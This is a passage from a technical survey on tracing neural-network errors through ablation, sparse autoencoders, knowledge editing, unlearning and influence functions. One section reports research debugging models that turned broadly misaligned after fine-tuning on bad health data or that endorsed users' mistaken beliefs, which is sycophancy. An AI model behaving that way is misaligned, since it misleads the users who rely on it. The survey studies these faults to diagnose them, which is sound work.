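Later layers were making up for the loss. For example, when the attention block in layer 18 was ablated, the one in layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a block that directly adds one point to an answer's score would seem to add only 0.3 in an ablation test. The model that McGrath and colleagues tested compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units and that earlier researchers had suspected of teaching networks to compensate.

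Part of the compensation may be simple arithmetic. Before computing the scores, a language model rescales its running total to a standard size. If an ablation makes the total smaller, the rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this step can make up for around 30% of the direct effect of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) on average. It also describes self-repair as noisy and hard to summarise in one number.

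Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair after a component is removed was already happening in the intact model. For example, one component might add 1 to a score while a later one always subtracts 0.7 times that amount. The intact model has a score of 0.3, and removing the first component lowers it to 0. Alternatively, the later component might be a backup that does nothing until the first is removed and then adds 0.7, so the score falls from 1 to 0.7. The drop is 0.3 in both cases, so a single ablation can't distinguish a component that always offsets the first from a backup. Weakening the first component by half can distinguish them, because the offsetting component subtracts half as much, while a backup may stay inactive until the reduction passes some threshold.

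Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of graded test on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. When the researchers changed those neurons by degrees, 68 of the 81 later components they measured responded roughly in proportion, with 52 opposing the original signal and 16 reinforcing it. These proportions may not hold for whole networks, because the researchers had picked components linked to words for truth and falsehood. The proportional pattern also broke down beyond a dose of −1, which is equivalent to setting the neuron to zero, as in the earlier example.

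Either explanation makes a weak ablation result poor evidence that a component had little to do with an error. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, a formal account of what caused a particular event, may help answer this. With a permanent counterweight, though, both components were already acting, and the ablation measures the net effect.

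### Looking for better parts

Neurons, attention heads and layers are parts of a network's design, but the functions the network learns in training don't necessarily correspond to them. Some researchers therefore look for other parts that errors could be traced to more easily.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. It first computes a strength for each feature from the activations x:

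fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding the features' directions dᵢ, scaled by these strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts e, c, b and d to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|.

The first term of the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few at a time. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any given token (a word or piece of a word). About 65% of its features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of its features responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. All three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.

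Weight decomposition splits up the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each piece reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes its result along another, u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. They applied this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they provided for, about 10,000 ended up in use, and the model needed only 205 of them on average at each position in a text.

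A piece counts as unimportant for an input if the model can do without it. Bushnaq and colleagues apply this strictly, requiring that removing *any* combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, leave the output unchanged. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. With max(a, b), a and b cannot both be unimportant if removing them together changes the output, but the rule does not determine which of the two should count as important.

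Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random removals together with a search for the combination that does the most damage.

### One feature behind two faults

Sparse autoencoders have helped to trace misbehaviour in language models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, examined two models at OpenAI. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on unrelated subjects as well. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

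They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They wanted to know which features made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Their autoencoder had about two million features, too many to ablate one by one, so they estimated the effect of each ablation by

(slope of the answer's log-probability along the feature) × (the feature's strength − its average strength).

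Estimating the effect of ablation from slopes is quick because one calculation gives the slopes for all features at once. The estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between a feature's actual strength and its average strength. Suppose the output is max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9, and the average value of a is 0. The slope for a is 1, so the estimated drop in the output from ablating a by setting it to its average is also 1. The true drop is 0.1 because b takes over, so the slope exaggerates how much the output depends on a.

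Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore checked the top 100 features by steering the models with each one. The same feature had the largest effect on both faults, increasing misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. This feature, which they named "provocative", responded to heated political argument, and strengthening it made a well-behaved model's answers aggressive and extreme.

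An engineer could use this result to start investigating two apparently separate faults in the same place. But it does not show that the feature alone was to blame. Many of the other top features also changed the behaviour, and strengthening a feature in a well-behaved model shows only that it *can* produce a fault, not that every faulty answer came from it. An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over this kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that some other features had weakened in the misaligned models, and that strengthening several of these could restore good behaviour. The fault therefore involved both overactive and underactive features.

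Developers also use such tools on models they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes sparse autoencoder features among the "practical tools" for investigating the model's behaviour.

### Features that split, vanish and change

A feature from an autoencoder is an estimate, and the survey by Shi and colleagues documents several ways it can go wrong. An autoencoder may split one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues created data with exactly two underlying features and found that a set of 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best set of two. In the language model GPT-2 small, they found one simple property of word position spread over at least ten features, which were active on mostly different prompts. Switching off one of the ten would probably correct only some of the errors involving this property.

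A feature can also be inactive where an engineer would expect it to be active. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", where a feature for the word itself carried the information about its first letter. The penalty on active features encourages this, because one feature that covers both the word and its spelling is penalized less than two. Someone investigating a spelling mistake in "short" would find the S feature inactive and might wrongly rule it out.

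Instability between training runs is a more limited problem. Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders of the same size from different random seeds, and 94% of the features in one had a fairly close match in the other. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the features that recur carry most of the useful signal. The other features change individually from run to run but tend to lie in the same small region of the activation space. Attributing an error to a group of related features may therefore be safer than attributing it to a single feature.

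Labels need particular caution because people also find patterns in random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an older language model. People found a pattern in 82% of cases for random directions and 80% for the model's own coordinates, but in only 14% for sentences chosen at random. The steering results are therefore much better evidence about the "provocative" feature than its name is. The cause of an error may also lie in the activity that an autoencoder fails to rebuild. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted a small language model by removing this remainder from its running total.

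Weight decomposition seems less prone to splitting. Shi and colleagues report that when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But the pieces do not fully reproduce the model. When the model runs only on the pieces marked important, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

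The pieces marked unimportant also fail the strict test. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations among them and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2, a drastic change, after 320. The researchers do not think a decomposition has to withstand every search, and random removals raised the loss only to 2.84. Still, a piece can appear unimportant in ordinary tests and matter a great deal once certain others are gone, as a and b do in max(a, b). An engineer can use the labels to decide where to look first, but not to rule out the remaining pieces.

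## Can one fact be located in the weights and changed alone?

A single fact is a good test of how far the things a network has learned can be separated, because it is small and has a definite right answer. Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining the model. Many editing methods start with localization, finding the weights or components that store the fact. These methods now produce the new answer almost every time, but they often work just as well when applied where the fact does not seem to be stored, and they disturb other things the model has learned.

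### Causal tracing

An ablation damages a working model to see what stops working. Causal tracing damages the input first and then looks for the activation that brings the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

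1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute from it as usual.

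If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the answer. The size of the recovery is the activation's indirect effect.

In tests of 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of only one kind of block at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points with feed-forward blocks and 1.6 with attention blocks. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

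### A layer as a store of keys and values

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts in a single feed-forward block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The activations k that reach W at the end of a subject's name are the key. The output Wk is the value, which holds what the model recalls about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

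1. Find the key k\* by averaging the activations for "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
2. Find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

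The third step needs only one formula:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction on the right measures how much of the edit carries over to another fact. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two keys, 60° apart. With C computed from these keys, the fraction is 0, so the edit does not change the second fact even though the keys overlap. If the same layer has five keys, arranged like the pentagon of features in the toy model, the fraction is 0.31 for the two keys nearest the edited one and −0.81 for the other two. Rewriting one fact then shifts two others by almost a third as much in the same direction, and two more by about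 four-fifths as much in the opposite direction. A linear store can keep all its facts separately editable only if it has at least as many dimensions as keys.

ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so for 99.6%, so getting a model to repeat a new answer is relatively easy.

### The best layer to edit

ROME's choice of layer came from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, and then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing them in layers 4–9 worked. The correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and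 close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that these edits were easy. ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held in harder tests, where Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including one that erased a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

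Both findings can be true because tracing finds where information about the answer passes through the unedited model, while an edit succeeds wherever a change is large enough to alter the answer. Each block adds its output to a running total, so one layer's output can outweigh that of others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 that adds 8 points to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, even though the later layers still add 5 points to "Seattle".

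Hase and colleagues summarise their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues still find this flexibility surprising, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, and arbitrarily reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

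A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited component stored the knowledge. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model, using probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple steering method, changing these heads made the model's answers much more truthful than changing random heads did. But when they searched for the best possible edit to each set, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own, and the probes had rated none of those five highly. So an engineer who fixes a fault by editing one component has not shown that this component caused it.

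### A new sibling for Prince

A correct edit to one fact should also change the answers that depend on it and leave the rest alone. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects. In one of its examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table lists what should be true of the model after that edit, with the percentage of tests of each kind that GPT-2 XL passed after edits with MEMIT, a later version of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

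| What should hold after the edit | Popular subjects | Random subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 6.7 | 58.4 |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 45.2 | 30.5 |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 21.2 | 49.8 |
| Prince Roger Nelson, the same man, has Carminowe as a sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 20.0 |
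| Prince's mother is the same as before | 24.3 | 36.2 |

These scores cover only edits that worked on the fact itself, and only tests that relied on facts the model got right before the edit. The last row is especially bad because the edit should not have affected facts such as the mother's name, yet the model got about two-thirds or more of them wrong afterwards. Edits to popular subjects did worst on direct logical consequences, possibly because so many other facts depend on those subjects.

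Average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across all the models and weight-editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested. In at least 68% of a sample of failures, the model gave a wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, rather than just repeating its old answer.

The best results came from putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could therefore work out many consequences of the new fact when it read it in the prompt, but changing the weights often failed to produce those consequences.

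*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success on the edited facts themselves but still much lower scores on questions that require several steps of reasoning from them. This gap appeared with both in-context editing and weight edits, and it was wider in smaller models.

### Unrelated facts and thousands of edits

Cohen and colleagues looked only at facts within two steps of the edited one, but edits can also alter answers with no apparent connection to it. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which editing a political fact changes the model's answer about music. They tried to predict such effects before making an edit. For each fact, they recorded the model's activations in one middle layer at the end of the subject's name. They measured the entanglement of two facts by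 the cosine of the angle between their activations.

In three models and with five editing methods, the higher the cosine between two facts, the more editing one tended to change the other. The rank correlations were between about 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that the cosine ordered the pairs exactly by the size of that change. This is roughly what the spillover formula for ROME implies, since more similar keys generally receive more of the edit. But Baser and colleagues chose the 1,000 pairs for each model to cover a wide range of effects, so the correlation could be weaker among pairs drawn at random. An engineer could still use the cosine to list the facts most at risk and test those first.

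Small disturbances add up over many successive edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods had deteriorated badly by 4,000 edits on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In *HiEdit*'s tests (2026), most of Llama-3-8B's general abilities declined sharply after 5,000 edits with existing methods. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to a few dominant directions in each weight matrix. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, which general abilities depend on heavily.

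This collapse is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues protected the dominant directions and largely preserved general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. With the method from *HiEdit*, scores on most general tests were close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also reports stable results after 10,000 edits, using updates equivalent to making all the edits in one batch. A joint solution can help because, as with the three data points, it does not depend on the order of the updates. However, general tests would not show whether a model can still correctly name Prince's mother.

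### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

To correct a fact, it may be enough to make the new answer more likely than the old one, but removing personal data takes more than that, because the old information may still be in the weights. Finding where a fact is stored could therefore matter more for unlearning than for editing. Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so two groups of researchers built models in which they chose the location themselves.

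Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They worked with value vectors, the rows of a feed-forward block's second matrix, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the running total when active. The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained all of a model's weights on the retain set, which was 90% of the questions.
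2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only these on the remaining questions, the forget set.
3. They ran an unlearning algorithm twice from that point, once on the same vectors and once on a different random 10%.

Knowing the right vectors made no significant difference with any of four unlearning algorithms on either model. On the Llama model, for example, one algorithm scored 0.619 when applied to the right vectors and 0.625 when applied to the wrong ones, on a measure that combines forgetting and retention, where higher is better.

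Lee and colleagues then considered whether the algorithms were too indirect, since they work by changing the model's final answers. They instead trained the chosen vectors to reproduce the feed-forward outputs the model produced before it learned the forget set. Training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones.

The experiment used five random seeds for each comparison, so it could have missed a small benefit. It tested how well the model forgot and retained information, but not how easily the forgotten information would come back.

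### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did test whether the information came back. The researchers divided 1,200 synthetic personal profiles, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5% of the eligible weights. They then continued pretraining two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When a model trained on text about someone in a group, a mask blocked updates to all weights outside that group's 5%. Ordinary text could still update every weight.

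The forget set came from three groups and the retain set from three others. For each of four kinds of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 200 profiles whose details the model had memorised, half to forget and half to keep. They then ran three existing unlearning methods (AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO) and a fourth, OracleGrad, which was given the location of the forget set's weights and changed only those.

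They measured each method's localization precision as the probability that a random weight from the forget set's slices scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. The score reflects how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed the weight. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect targeting gives 1. There are several reasonable ways to compute the score, and Boglioni and colleagues gave each method the one that suited it best. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

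| Method | Forgotten text the model still reproduced | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 |

SimNPO therefore removed most of the addresses from the model's answers while targeting the weights where they had been learned only slightly more than other weights. No standard method scored above 0.516 on any kind of detail in either model. OracleGrad's precision was high because the researchers had supplied the location, but they could use it to test whether forgetting lasts when a method targets the right weights.

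For this test they fine-tuned each model on other people's details, prompted it 200 times about each forgotten person and counted how many of the 100 profiles leaked at least once. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after OracleGrad.

The advantage over SimNPO disappeared for phone and driver's licence numbers, where the two methods resisted equally well. After unlearning with MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, despite the method's precision of 0.5. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad uses a different unlearning algorithm from the other three. The storage was artificial, and "local" meant a random scatter of hundreds of millions of weights in the larger model. Even with this artificial setup, the models failed to memorise the profiles reliably when each group had only 1% or 2%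 of the weights.

### Is localization useless or badly done?

Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Boglioni and colleagues. Changing any of many sets of weights may stop a model from giving an answer, while changing the weights where it was learned makes the answer harder to recover. A direct test would be to apply the same algorithm to those weights and to others, then try to recover the answer in each case.

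There is some evidence that better localization helps in ordinary models too. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) suspected that methods like causal tracing tend to select the components that turn a fact into an answer, and that editing those components leaves the fact itself in place. They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations of different layers, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

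Edits to the feed-forward blocks in those layers held up better when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions. When they retrained the model on half of the original facts, the other half also came back more slowly, or not at all. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than changing the whole model, and sometimes did worse. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) also reports a better balance between unlearning and accuracy than earlier localization methods achieved. By contrast, the three published methods that Lee and colleagues tested did worse than choosing value vectors at random.

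Localization can therefore help with editing, but causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. A better guide seems to help more with making a change last than with making it work at first. Any guide may also go out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked, during fine-tuning, the components that two models used for various tasks. The important attention components changed considerably, even for a task the model already did well, while the important feed-forward components were more stable. A map of where a model stores facts may therefore stay more accurate after an update than a map of its other skills.

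Boglioni and colleagues doubt that ordinary models always store memories locally enough for precise removal. They suggest that when the training data is sensitive, it may be better to confine what the model memorises to chosen weights from the start.

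## Can a wrong output be traced to particular training examples?

An engineer who can't find an error's source in the weights can look for it in the training data. A model may give a wrong date because a web page in its training data did, and correcting the page might be easier than editing a layer. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Current methods find data that matters, but a high score often poorly predicts what would happen if someone deleted the example.

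### Retraining without the example

The ideal test is to train the model again without the example and compare the results. Because the random seed also affects the result, the comparison should cover many runs of each kind. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman used such a comparison to define memorization. The memorization score of example i is

P(right on i after training on all the data) − P(right on i after training on everything except i),

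where P is the probability over the random choices in training, and "right" means giving the label in the data. Suppose a photograph of a cat carries the label "truck". If 95% of models that trained on the photograph call it a truck, but only 2% of the others do, its score is 0.93. A typical photograph of a truck might score 0.01, because the model would recognise it anyway.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, extends the score to pairs of examples. It measures the influence of example i on another example j by comparing how often the same two groups of models get j right. For debugging, j is the input with the wrong answer. A negative score means models get j right more often when trained without i.

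The three data points from the opening section show that even this ideal test can assign more blame than there is error. The fit to all three has weights of 4/3, so it predicts 4/3 for A, whose target is 1. Deleting C and refitting brings the prediction to exactly 1, so C seems to account for the whole error. But deleting B instead also brings it to 1, so the blame adds up to twice the error, as it did with the min(a, b) network. B and C may both be accurate, since the error arises only because no pair of weights fits all three points.

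Testing every example this way takes at least one new training run per example. Feldman and Zhang instead trained many models on random subsets of the data and reused them for every example, comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it. Even so, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe leave-one-out retraining as taking too much computation to be practical, even for small models.

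### Estimating the effect from slopes and curvature

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from statistics. Let Lᵢ(w) be the loss on example i when the weights are w. Subtracting a fraction ε of that loss from the total gives

Σⱼ Lⱼ(w) − ε Lᵢ(w).

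With ε = 0 this is the ordinary training loss, and with ε = 1 example i is gone. At the lowest point of the loss its slope is zero, so the gradient of the total loss must equal ε times gᵢ, the gradient of the loss on example i. As ε rises from zero, the lowest point moves. The gradient of the total loss then changes at the rate H × dw/dε, where H is the curvature, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how each slope changes with each weight. For the two sides to stay equal,

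H × dw/dε = gᵢ, and therefore dw/dε = H⁻¹gᵢ.

This is the rate at which the weights *start* to move. The estimate assumes that they keep moving at the same rate until ε reaches 1, so that deleting example i changes the weights by about H⁻¹gᵢ. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the estimated change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

When the test input is the training example itself, the influence score is called self-influence, a term that *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) traces to Koh and Liang. An example's self-influence is high if the model fits it badly, which makes its gradient large, and if moving the parameters along that gradient would raise the loss on the other examples only slightly. Of the measures that require no retraining, self-influence is the closest to a memorization score.

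The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and weights that minimize it. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang trained one on handwritten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on the test image's loss and removed them one at a time, retraining the model each time. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss.

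### Leverage

For the three data points, take half the squared error as the loss, so that each gradient is the error times the inputs. The prediction for C is 8/3 and its target is 3, which gives an error of −1/3 and a gradient of (−1/3, −1/3). H has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The estimated effect of deleting C is then

H⁻¹g = (−1/9, −1/9),

but the true change is from 4/3 to 1, or −1/3 for each weight.

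The estimate is too small because C supplies much of the curvature itself. Deleting C removes its pull on the weights and also its resistance to their moving away, but H still includes that resistance. For least squares, the exact change is

H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the example's leverage and xᵢ is its inputs. C has a leverage of 2/3, so the true change is three times the estimate.

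A and B also have a leverage of 2/3, so all three estimates are too small by the same factor and their relative sizes are right. When leverage varies between points, the ranking can be wrong too. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives an example from linear regression in which the influence function ranks one point highest, but deleting the point with the most leverage changes the prediction more.

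In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so the correction is usually small when there are a thousand examples for every weight and large when there are about as many examples as weights. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ordinary influence functions are comparatively inaccurate for models with many weights, and proposes subtracting each example's own curvature from H before solving. For C, this leaves a matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the estimate becomes exactly −1/3.

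### Duplicates

Correcting for leverage does not solve the problem of groups. Suppose the data contains several exact copies of C. The table gives exact values for either weight.

| Copies of C | Fitted weight | Change if one copy goes | Sum of these changes over all copies | Change if all copies go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| 2 | 1.400 | −0.067 | −0.133 | −0.400 |
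| 10 | 1.476 | −0.0025 | −0.025 | −0.476 |

If a training example appears twice, each copy has little influence alone because the other still pulls the weights towards the same answer. With ten copies, the separate effects add up to only a nineteenth of the joint effect. If ten websites repeat the same wrong date, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, and a method that accurately measures single deletions would then score all ten near zero.

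One remedy is to estimate the effect of the whole group at once, subtracting the curvature of every copy from H. This is a Newton step, and it is exact for least squares. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) tested it on logistic regression, including an artificial dataset of 65,536 examples. The Newton step was much more accurate than adding up single-example estimates, especially for larger deletions. Dividing the sum of rescaled estimates by the fraction of the data that remains also worked well there. But with ten copies of C, that division only changes the sum from −0.025 to −0.15. Copies are an extreme case, but they are common in text from the web, and an engineer has to find them before treating them as a group.

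### What the estimate means in a neural network

Most of the assumptions behind the derivation fail for neural networks. The loss is not convex, and developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. H may then have no inverse, so researchers add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For each of five networks trained on handwritten digits, they deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. The table shows how well the estimated changes in test loss correlated with three versions of the true change.

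| Network | Retrained from the original starting weights | Trained further from the final weights | Adjusted locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the correlations in the first two columns are rough, but they give no sign that the estimates predict retraining. The last column uses what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished network and finds the weights that minimise

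(change in predictions on the training data) − ε × (loss on example i) + (λ/2) × |change in weights|².

The middle term pushes the network to do worse on example i, while the other two keep its predictions and weights close to what they were. Influence functions therefore approximate how nudging the finished network away from an example would change it, rather than what network would have resulted from training without that example.

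Bae and colleagues argue that this local quantity is often good enough, for instance when looking for mislabelled examples. That seems right for searches where a person will check the results. It is less satisfactory for determining whether the error would have occurred without a particular document, because that depends on what the model would have learned in a different training run.

### Scaling up to language models

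A model with 67 million weights, small by current standards, has a curvature matrix with about 4.5 quadrillion entries. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated influence for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices. Their examples suggested that influence depends less on shared wording in large models than in small ones. But they had no independent record of what the models had learned from each training text.

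Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created such a record by controlling the data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed the sentences containing it from the training text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, and kept only the questions that the first got right and the second got wrong. The missing sentences had evidently made the difference on these questions. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. Their models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

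The best methods had these success rates:

- For quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern.
- For question word order and for words like "anymore", which usually need a negative, the figure was up to 51%.
- For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%.
- For facts, it was at most 35% with one body of text and 26% with Wikipedia.

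These rates are well above chance in a pool of about five million sentences, but even the best method usually misses on facts. On Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two places. The rankings were also based on comparing each sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one, which a debugger may not be able to do. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the right answer alone was not enough.

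A sentence without the property may still have influenced the output. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such sentences matter. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside every sentence their filters recognised as an instance of the pattern. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch.

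Deleting the sentences the method picked for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences for one pattern usually had little effect on the others, so the method had not simply picked generally useful sentences.

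This is good evidence that influence scores can pick out data that matters, even in networks where they fail to predict the effect of deleting one example. But the result concerns 60,000 sentences together, so it doesn't show that the top sentence, or even the top hundred, made a measurable difference. Dai and colleagues also warn that the scores may miss redundant groups, as they would miss the ten copies of C.

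### Tracing a behaviour instead of a sentence

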